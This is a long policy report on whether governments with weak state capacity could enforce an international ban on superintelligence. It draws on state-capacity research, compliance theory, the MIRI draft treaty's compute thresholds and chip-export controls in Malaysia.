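# Can governments with weak institutions enforce a ban on AI development?

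## What state capacity is, and why a worldwide ban might depend on it

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want a worldwide ban on building it. The ban would have to hold everywhere, because a system trained in one country could harm all the others. Every government that joined would have to find the large computers on its territory, register them, monitor what their owners run on them and punish anyone who broke the rule. Many governments struggle to do this even for land, taxes or lorries. They lack what political scientists call state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. State capacity requires the means to gather information, tax, inspect and punish.

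Weak state capacity may not prevent a ban from working, because so few places make or house the hardware. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, note that making advanced AI chips relies heavily on a handful of sites, such as those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They count more than 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. If a few governments can decide who gets the chips, a country that gets none has nothing to inspect.

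Or perhaps weak states are where people would evade a ban. Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. A company that can no longer train its models at home has a reason to look for a country whose officials cannot check, and such a country becomes more attractive as enforcement improves elsewhere. Current counts of data centres cannot settle this, because a ban would change where people build.

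### The power to order and the power to carry out

Discussions of state capacity usually start with a distinction that the sociologist Mann (1984) drew in *The autonomous power of the state* between two ways a state can be strong. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann's illustration is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can have anyone near her beheaded but poses little danger to subjects out of her sight. In a modern democracy the balance is reversed. Its leaders cannot execute people on a whim, but its tax office knows what nearly everyone earns and collects tax at source.

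Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, so Mann distinguishes four types of state. Feudal states have little of either, bureaucratic states (today's capitalist democracies) have only infrastructural power, and authoritarian states have both. Imperial states, which have high despotic but low infrastructural power, pose a particular problem for a ban. Such a government can sign a treaty quickly and jail whomever it likes without knowing what is in its own warehouses, so its signature, even if sincere, does little to ensure that the ban is enforced.

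Infrastructural power also takes time to build. The economists Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, put this into a simple model with two periods. In each period the government chooses a tax rate *t* and a level of legal protection *p*, but it cannot choose freely:

*t* ≤ τ and *p* ≤ π

Here τ is fiscal capacity (a revenue service, a system for monitoring taxpayers) and π is legal capacity (courts, judges, property registers). Fiscal capacity limits the tax rate because people can move their business into the informal economy, where they keep a fraction 1 − τ of their returns. A tax rate above τ would drive them there. If τ is 0.2, no rate above 20 per cent will work, even if parliament passes it. The government can raise τ and π, but only for the next period, and it has to pay for the increase now, before it knows how much it will need them.

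Besley and Persson find that the two kinds of capacity typically reinforce each other, and that governments tend to invest in them when the whole population shares an interest in some public good. Their main example is war. Britain introduced its first income tax under the pressure of the Napoleonic wars. A later summary, VoxEU's *State capacity and development clusters*, adds a third kind, "collective capacity", which is the ability to provide goods such as health and education. Timing is a problem for a ban, because a government that joined next year would have to enforce it with the courts, registers and inspectors that its predecessors had paid for.

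### Measuring it

Nobody can observe state capacity directly. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, therefore infer it from its traces. They take 21 indicators of a state's ability to raise revenue, to keep order and to administer, among them the frequency of censuses, the share of tax that comes from incomes and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. For each indicator *k*, in country *i* and year *t*, they assume that

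*x*ₖᵢₜ = *c*ₖ + λₖ*y*ᵢₜ + εₖ

where *x* is the indicator, *y* the hidden capacity, λ the strength of the link between them, *c* a constant and ε noise. A statistical procedure then finds the values of *y* that best fit all the indicators together. The result is a yearly score for up to 163 countries from 1960 to 2015, running from −2.31 to 2.96.

Hanson and Sigman expected a state's abilities to tax, coerce and administer to support one another, and they tested whether they could still distinguish the three in the data. Their model converged reliably only when it estimated a single score, which suggests that the three mostly occur together. The quality of a country's official statistics correlates with that score at 0.83, while the number of police officers per head has almost no correlation with it (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak rulers often hire more security forces because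 they are weak. The quality of a state's census is therefore a better guide to whether it could keep a register of AI chips than the size of its police force.

The Hanson–Sigman score predicts outcomes that were not used to build it. In one experiment, economists posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to send them back. About 60 per cent came back. Among countries with the same income per head, those scoring one point higher had a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and sent the letters back 69 days sooner.

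The index leaves out much that matters for a ban, though. It gives one number for a whole country, while Hanson and Sigman point to research on how far capacity varies between agencies and regions. A weak state may run one excellent agency, and a chip register might need only one. None of the 21 indicators concerns technical inspection. The index scores a state lower if more of its tax revenue comes from foreign trade, because border taxes are easier to collect than others. This is mildly encouraging for a ban that relies on controlling chip imports, since many weak states have had the most practice at the border, although a state that can charge duty on a crate may not be able to tell what is inside it. The data are also old. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, the copy that the University of Gothenburg's data service downloaded in November 2025, ends in 2015, before the present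 AI industry existed.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave out results such as school enrolment or infant mortality, because these depend on what rulers choose to fund as well as on what the state is able to do. Low enrolment, for example, could mean that a state is unable to run better schools or that its rulers prefer to spend the money on something else.

A ban would raise this problem at once. Suppose that a country's register of AI chips is empty although satellite pictures show a large new data centre. The ministry may have no engineers, or the minister may have told them to stay at home. In either case, the government has reasons to misrepresent its capacity. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that incapacity is a defence, and that if the other parties accept it, the conduct is, strictly speaking, not a violation.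 A government that does not want to enforce the ban therefore has reason to claim that it lacks the means. One that really does lack them may prefer to claim success, if it fears embarrassment or the loss of aid.

The difficulty remains even when the state is strong and conscientious. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space while staying within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against a set of internal rules and, according to Chayes and Chayes, applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the design limits that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. It may be similarly hard to tell from outside whether a cluster of chips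 is running a permitted or a forbidden job.

Offering a government free foreign inspectors can help show whether it wants to enforce a ban. A refusal is some evidence that it doesn't, but far from conclusive, because governments also refuse foreign inspectors out of pride or to protect secrets unrelated to AI.

### Capture and mock compliance

A regulator can also fail with plenty of staff and money, if the firms it regulates control its decisions. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist Stigler (1971) argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation for itself, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In the early 1930s, for example, when lorries were beginning to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's payload to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds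 if it served only one and so did not compete with the trains. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had enough power to keep out every new trunk carrier for three decades after its creation in 1938.

Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. People have since applied it rather loosely. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, which requires that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's "consistently or repeatedly", and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Friendly relations or one bad decision would not be enough. Carpenter has added, in ProMarket, that capture ranges from weak to strong. Capture matters for a ban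 because training and equipment, the usual remedies for a weak agency, don't fix it and make a captured agency better at serving the industry.

In mock compliance, a government creates the laws and offices that a commitment requires but does not use them. The political scientist Andrew Walter applied the term to East Asian governments that adopted international financial standards after the 1997 crisis. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a related idea, "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation gains legitimacy by copying the outward form of successful organisations without gaining the ability to do the work. Mimicry need not be meant to deceive, since officials may believe that competence will follow once the office exists.

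### AI offices that have not opened

AI policy already has cases of rules that exist on paper but are not carried out in practice. In April 2026, Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants now at the University of Melbourne, reviewed several of them in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*.

Bangladesh's new national AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, but the country's major government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the seven bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another part of government, most of them with no background in machine learning. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023 and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but the Responsible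 AI Office it promised did not yet exist. Indonesia's strategy dates from 2020, but its AI Ethics Council did not exist either.

Rwanda is the most instructive of the four because its general improvement did not produce a working Responsible AI Office. It is among the five countries whose scores rose most between 1975 and 2015 in Hanson and Sigman's index, and Chowdhury and Das credit it with raising internet access from 26 to 62 per cent of the population in four years. Its policy of April 2023 would cost an estimated US$76.5 million over five years, but the government had raised US$1.2 million, or 1.6 per cent, by the end of that first year at the latest. More may have come in since, but the office had still not opened three years later.

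This is probably not mock compliance in Walter's sense, since no treaty obliged these governments to do anything, and Chowdhury and Das blame shortages of staff and money, not bad faith. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, likewise reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that many countries lack the skills, institutions and finance for AI governance even where the political will exists. Cai and Guan argue that it is not difficult to get developing countries to sign an agreement, but that it is hard to enable them to evaluate a model.

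These cases may be an imperfect guide to enforcing a ban, because the policies cover AI in lending, policing, health care and much else, and assessing such systems takes skill in every sector. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would be a narrower task, involving chips and the buildings that house them. An agency that could never audit every bank's lending software might still be able to monitor three data centres.

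Nigeria raises the other worry, which is capture. According to Chowdhury and Das, a Google report explicitly guided the country's 2025 AI strategy and recommended prioritizing cloud services, which Google sells. Citing the journal *Just Security*, they also say that Google committed US$2.1 million to the strategy's development. This is not yet capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires a pattern of decisions against the public interest. But capture might begin this way, when a government short of expertise accepts it from companies.

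Rich countries have these problems too. The European Union has decades of regulatory experience and an office of about 140 people supporting its AI Act. Its 27 member states had until August 2025 to meet a series of governance milestones, but only eight had formally designated their enforcement bodies. The organisations writing the technical standards also missed their deadline. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has since revised the timetable for several of the duties on high-risk systems. The paper's framework scores what national policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement, so a high score would not be evidence that a country could police a ban.

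### Help or punishment

How other states should respond when one fails to carry out a ban depends on why states break treaties. Scholars of international relations have argued about that since the 1990s.

Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely cheat on treaties deliberately, and that most apparent breaches come from unclear treaty language, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They admit that no one can verify how often states comply in general, and they treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption. Their most useful contrast is between treaties that limit what states themselves do and treaties that require states to control what others do. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and any state, however poor, can refrain from doing so. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide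 also binds states, but its aim is to change what power stations and drivers do. To comply, a government needs legislation, detailed regulations, technical judgement and money. Even rich states can fail at this. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to work best.

For most governments, a ban on superintelligence would be much more like the sulphur treaty than the test ban, because private companies own so many of the computers.

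The remedies that follow from this view are technical help, money, clearer rules and more openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call those who hold it the managerial school and think they have misread the evidence. They imagine a school board member who cuts rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at the concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones that require little of them. For example, the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

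Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge 100 per cent tariffs if left alone. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. To deter cheating, each threatens to return to high tariffs for some number of periods. A threat of only two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Different assumptions would change these figures, but would not much affect the conclusion that deeper cuts need stronger threats.

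Downs and colleagues' historical evidence is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was demanding, and its parties knowingly broke it. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. World trade rules gained stronger penalties as they grew more demanding. But the big arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were also demanding and had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing anyway, which is plausible but makes their thesis harder to refute. Nearly all their cases also involve governments that could have complied, so the cases show that capable states cheat, but not how much noncompliance elsewhere is due to incapacity.

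The two sides also differ in how much failure they can accept. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which most American drivers exceed a little without the system breaking down. They expect national security treaties to demand stricter compliance, though states tolerate some departures even there. A ban on superintelligence would have an unusually small margin for failure because, although late paperwork from forty countries might do no harm, one finished system could defeat the ban's purpose.

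A ban's depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, would vary enormously between parties. For the United States or China, it would be about as deep as a treaty can be, since both would give up something they are spending heavily to get. A country with no AI industry would give up almost nothing. The managerial remedy looks right for such a country, because its government has little reason to cheat and may just need engineers and a budget. But that would change if a foreign company offered to build a large data centre there, bringing jobs and tax revenue, on the understanding that nobody would inspect it.

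## What a draft agreement against superintelligence would require of each government

By late 2026 the idea of a ban had reached Congress, Westminster and the United Nations. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to get round a ban, and would commit the country to seeking agreements and export controls that stop superintelligence everywhere. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, and more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support. The government opposes the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’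 AI*). When a peer asked about talks with other countries on regulating superintelligence, the Foreign Office described sharing research on risks and mentioned no treaty (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At the UN General Assembly in September, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". In November, Al Jazeera reported, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which is a large obstacle because a ban could hardly work without the United States.

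*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what a government would have to do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles with commentary. They call its numbers best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. MIRI's later, shorter *Summary* keeps the same thresholds.

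The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would do the daily work under the Council. Other governments could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations and adopt amendments they opposed, so a country's duties might grow without its consent.

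The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This helps a weak state because its officials only have to determine how many chips there are and how much computation they have done, not what a system can do or what its makers intend.

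### Who would have to do what

The draft counts the calculations used to train a system in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2023. The government must declare any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents and shares a site, a fast connection or a task.

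| Duty | The state where the chips or researchers are | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training (Article IV) | Bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and reports those above 10²² before they start | US and Chinese inspectors approve each reported run on site |
| Chip clusters (V) | Finds every covered cluster and consolidates it into declared facilities within 120 days; renews its register every 90 days; gives 14 days' notice of transfers | The Technical Body approves transfers; other parties monitor the consolidation |
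| Chip production (VI) | Little, unless it has chip factories | Chip makers accept monitoring from fabrication to installation |
| Chip use (VII) | Admits continuous monitoring at declared facilities | The Technical Body chooses the methods |
| Research (VIII–IX) | Runs an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes banned work | The US and China interview researchers and supply auditors |
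| Challenge inspections (X) | Opens a suspected site within 24 hours | The US and China must both agree to the inspection |

The draft would set a strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. But the rules leave the host government with little technical work. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it must send the Technical Body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and both must agree in writing before the run begins. The host government could meet these requirements without any engineers who can read the code, as long as nobody in the country trains a model without declaring it.

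The duties on chips are harder to carry out. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would count as a covered cluster. MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Within 120 days, the government must find every such cluster and record its location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. Large data centres can stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Broken chips count as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which would rule out some remote sites.

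Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters, but an appendix to the draft allows one day for those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Scher and colleagues evidently doubt that even capable governments could find the smallest clusters in 120 days. The appendix still assumes that each state was already tracking its clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty took effect. A government that starts with no sales records and no inspectors would fall behind schedule within the first week.

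Once the chips are in declared facilities, the host government's job would get easier. Foreign inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters would monitor what the chips are doing, and if the Technical Body could not be sure what they were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Checking that chips stay off takes much less skill than finding out what they are computing.

Controlling chip production would fall mainly to a few governments with strong institutions. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory. China's emerging supply chain is an exception, but China would be a founding party to the agreement. Any factory that the Technical Body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

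The research duties would require each party to have a kind of agency that many governments lack altogether. The agency must know the local researchers, explain to them which work is prohibited, punish violations and have a secure way to take in accidental discoveries. The ban extends to funding, hosting, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Few of the 5,000 work in poor countries now, so an agency there might have almost nobody to watch until someone moved in to escape the rules at home. It would then need staff who could distinguish better ways to train a medical model, which the draft permits, from better ways to train a general one. Chowdhury and Das found that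 governments struggled to hire such people even for ordinary AI regulation. The draft also covers the case of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and it makes all three governments responsible.

A challenge inspection would require less expertise but a good deal of authority. Any party could request one, up to a limit of 20 a year in any one country. The host and the requesting party would both have to accept the inspectors. While the inspectors travel, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site, since the evidence might fit in a van. But opening a site within 24 hours requires a government that the site's guards will obey, and they may not obey it if the owner is a general or a relative of the president. Both Council members must also agree, which creates another gap because a host on good terms with Washington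 or Beijing could hope for a veto.

The draft makes no allowance for a government's inability to comply, which Chayes and Chayes count as a defence. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions, whether or not the government could have prevented it. As a last resort, parties may use cyber operations or military force against any "State or other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence. They could therefore bomb a private warehouse even if the government of that country did not know what was inside.

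### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

The time that a cluster needs for a training run depends on three things:

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *s*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *N* the number of chips and *s* the speed of each. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format that saves time. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half of that, so *s* is about 10¹⁵. The table combines their results with their view of how easily someone could find a cluster of each size. The prices scale up their figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, and the column for 10²³ FLOP follows from the same formula.

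| H100s | Price of the chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Low |
| 100 | $3 million | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Probably good for intelligence services |

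Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips partly because a cluster that size would need about two years to complete a forbidden training run, which is impractically long. For larger clusters, the appendix sets deadlines for authorities to find them before they can reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 12 days, and authorities are supposed to find it by day 10. A cluster of 100 chips would take 117 days, and the deadline is day 100. A capable state that met these deadlines would catch most such clusters just before they finished.

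If a slow state took a year to find a cluster of 100 chips, the cluster could already have done about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft agreement's limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips could have done about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to MIRI, only about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and the first was GPT-4.

The column for 10²³ FLOP shows a weakness in the threshold. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so nobody can take them back. A cluster of sixteen chips, small enough to escape registration, could therefore break one of the treaty's main prohibitions by passing the post-training limit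 after 73 days.

These times are somewhat short because they assume 50 per cent use, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". Somebody working in secret with a mixture of second-hand chips would probably do worse. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce superintelligence. Nobody knows what scale of training would, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin. One undiscovered cluster of 100 chips in a weak state would breach the treaty but, with the methods of 2025, would hardly be a catastrophe. A thousand chips running undisturbed for a year would be more worrying.

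How a cluster can be found depends on its size. Above 10,000 chips, satellites can detect the building, its electrical substation and its waste heat, and foreign governments can look for these without the host's help. At 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues rate satellite pictures as only somewhat useful. At 16, the methods they still rate as very useful for a domestic search are compulsory reporting, paying owners to hand in chips, sting operations and black-market surveillance. All of these require local police, officials or money. Foreign inspectors can use tip-offs and sales records at that size, but running sting operations in another country would raise questions of sovereignty.

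So the success of a ban would depend most on local policing for clusters of between 16 and a few thousand chips. Electricity use might help a weak state find clusters at the upper end of that range. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) needs between 1.6 and 2.4 megawatts, depending on how efficient the building is. They consider this a significant load for grids that are already unreliable, and a power company that rations electricity may notice such a large new customer sooner than one with plenty to spare. But data centres in these countries keep diesel generators for when the grid fails, and if other large businesses do too, a cluster running on its own generators might not look unusual. A cluster of 100 chips would need only about a tenth as much power, which would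 be hard to detect whether it came from the grid or from generators.

### The dangerous size is shrinking

The table assumes that training methods stay the same, but they have been improving fast. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a run that once took *C*₀ would take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3ᵗ

A job that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four. Sixteen chips that needed two years for the job at the start would then need 81 days and nine days, respectively. Finishing it in 117 days would take 100 chips at the start, 33 after one year and 11 after two. Eleven chips are below the threshold for registration, so even a perfect register would not include them.

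The estimate may well be out of date, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the FLOP needed would fall a hundredfold in 6.6 years instead of 4.2. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the same fall would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

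The draft set its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the 2025 frontier to keep a margin, but that margin may already have shrunk. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would now produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3, which took three times as much compute. MIRI has not changed the limit.

The research ban exists to stop this decline, and if it worked completely, the figures in the table would stay as they are. If one country fails to stop a laboratory from finding a better training method, and the method gets out, every other government has to look for smaller clusters than before. The draft lets the head of the Technical Body change the thresholds at once, for thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. Scher and colleagues already mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold. That would cover any building with two eight-chip servers, whereas the present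 threshold requires three. The Technical Body could easily change the number, but each host state would have to search again for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### Where the chips are

Most governments would have few large clusters to look for at first. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the "regions" (groups of data centres) where six big American and Chinese cloud companies rented out computing power in October 2023. They found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China had 27 of these GPU regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. H100s, then the best chips for training, were available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

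Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries into a "Compute North", with chips good enough to develop AI, a "Compute South", whose older chips are more useful for running finished models, and a "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI computing. The Desert is by far the largest group. South Africa was the only African country on the list, with one GPU region. Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico had two each, all with a type of chip that dates from 2017.

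However, the census covers only places where anyone can rent a chip, and it doesn't count the chips there. It leaves out private clusters, which someone trying to evade a ban would surely prefer. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed expected any smuggled chips in China to be in private clusters for that reason.

It is also three years old, and a country can leave the Desert quickly. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023, none with GPUs. Syed and colleagues describe a campus there meant to hold 2.5 million Nvidia chips and draw up to 5 gigawatts, roughly Kenya's entire generating capacity. The Emirates are rich and may well be able to monitor one enormous site.

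Many poorer countries' governments want more AI computing within their borders. Syed and colleagues count 52 developing countries with active programmes for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and govern itself, and more than $200 billion in commitments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026. Forty-nine African countries have endorsed the Kigali Declaration and a $60 billion fund for AI. The MIRI draft doesn't rule out these plans, since parties could keep their chips and run existing models on them. But it would require these governments to accept foreign supervision of equipment they are buying to become more independent.

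Some of the new programmes could make a chip register easier to keep. India has deployed 34,381 GPUs through 14 cloud companies, an average of about 2,500 each. Scher and colleagues are unsure that outsiders could find a cluster of that size, but the Indian government backed the programme and can presumably ask where the chips went. Bangladesh's AI policy calls for the state to buy GPUs centrally for all its agencies. This would produce a single set of invoices, which is a better start for a register than most weak states have, but it would not cover chips that private buyers import.

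Foreign companies run many of the largest sites, so their home governments could enforce a ban where the host government is weak, and the host would have to do little more than allow it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value, which is probably an underestimate because information from China is scarce. Under international law a state may regulate its own companies abroad. The United States could therefore order an American operator in Nairobi to keep records, check what its customers are running and refuse forbidden jobs, and China could do the same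 for a Chinese operator in Ghana, Zambia or Bangladesh.

But Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which make up 36 per cent of the value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the figures were 48 per cent of projects and 25 per cent of value. The lower shares of value suggest that the projects without an identified operator are mostly smaller ones. These figures describe the public record and do not show that anyone is hiding something, and many of the projects have nothing to do with AI. Still, the projects that neither the US nor the Chinese government could reach through its own companies seem to be mainly of the size for which the draft relies on local officials.

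### Countries that stay out, and countries that need help

A government that doubted its ability to do all this might not join. MIRI's main reply to the objection that superintelligence could then emerge in a country outside the agreement is that such a country would not have the chips. Parties could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-party states without permission, which the Technical Body would deny by default. Chips already in those states would wear out or become obsolete. Companies from outside could rent computing power inside the coalition, but only under supervision. Parties would also refuse to import AI services from non-party states, and could escalate to sanctions, sabotage and finally force.

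The argument is convincing for a country that has few chips and no means of making them, at least while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. It weakens as the number needed falls, because a large embargo can let 100 chips through even if it stops nearly all of them. The threat of punishment is less convincing. MIRI gives North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies such norms, but the commentary on the draft's withdrawal clause points out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

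MIRI expects small countries to be the most hesitant, because monitoring would be costly relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity to build on. It proposes attracting them with access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and says that richer parties should support lower-income countries with "technical assistance and cost-sharing". The founding members would also have done much of the expensive early work by the time others joined.

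The draft treaty does not turn this promise into an obligation. The members of the Executive Council would pay the Technical Body's regular budget, which spares poor countries the cost of the international inspectors. According to the appendix, a government may ask for outside help in finding its clusters. But no article creates a fund for national registers, police or research agencies, names a sum, or makes a country's duties depend on receiving help. Without guaranteed funding, a country as short of money for AI policy as Rwanda might never open its agency.

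The agreement would presume approval for sales of AI chips to parties and refusal for sales to other states. A government that wanted a data centre would therefore have a strong reason to sign even if it could not carry out its duties under the agreement, which would encourage compliance on paper only. From the coalition's point of view, a weak state that signed and acquired 5,000 chips could be more dangerous than if it had stayed out and had none.

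The draft contains a partial remedy. Monitors would track each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared cluster, so the host government would not have to find it. The Technical Body could also require a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places. A state with weak institutions might agree to keep all its large clusters at one site near an airport, with foreign inspectors permanently present, or to have none and use the coalition's clusters remotely. Under either arrangement, the state would only have to watch for chips that arrive by other routes, but it would give up much of the independence that sovereign AI programmes are meant to provide.

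Both the embargo on outsiders and the tracking of new chips depend on officials being able to stop chips from being resold across borders. The record so far is poor. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls.

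## AI chip controls in Malaysia and its neighbours, 2025–2026

Much of that smuggling seems to have gone through Southeast Asia, and since 2025 the United States has pressed governments there to stop it. This is the closest test so far of what MIRI's draft would require of a host government. Officials in Malaysia and Singapore have had to track AI chips across borders and identify who uses them, mainly for the United States' purposes.

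Malaysia is a middle-income country with a fairly capable government, and Singapore's government is among the most capable anywhere, so their experience shows roughly the best that a weaker state could expect. However, their task was in one respect harder than enforcing a ban would be, because a government that joined a ban would presumably see some danger in superintelligence, whereas Malaysia has no obvious reason of its own to keep chips from China.

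### A permit to leave, but none to enter

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its rules also cover chips that reach China through a buyer in a third country. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for high-performance American AI chips leaving the country, including those only in transit.

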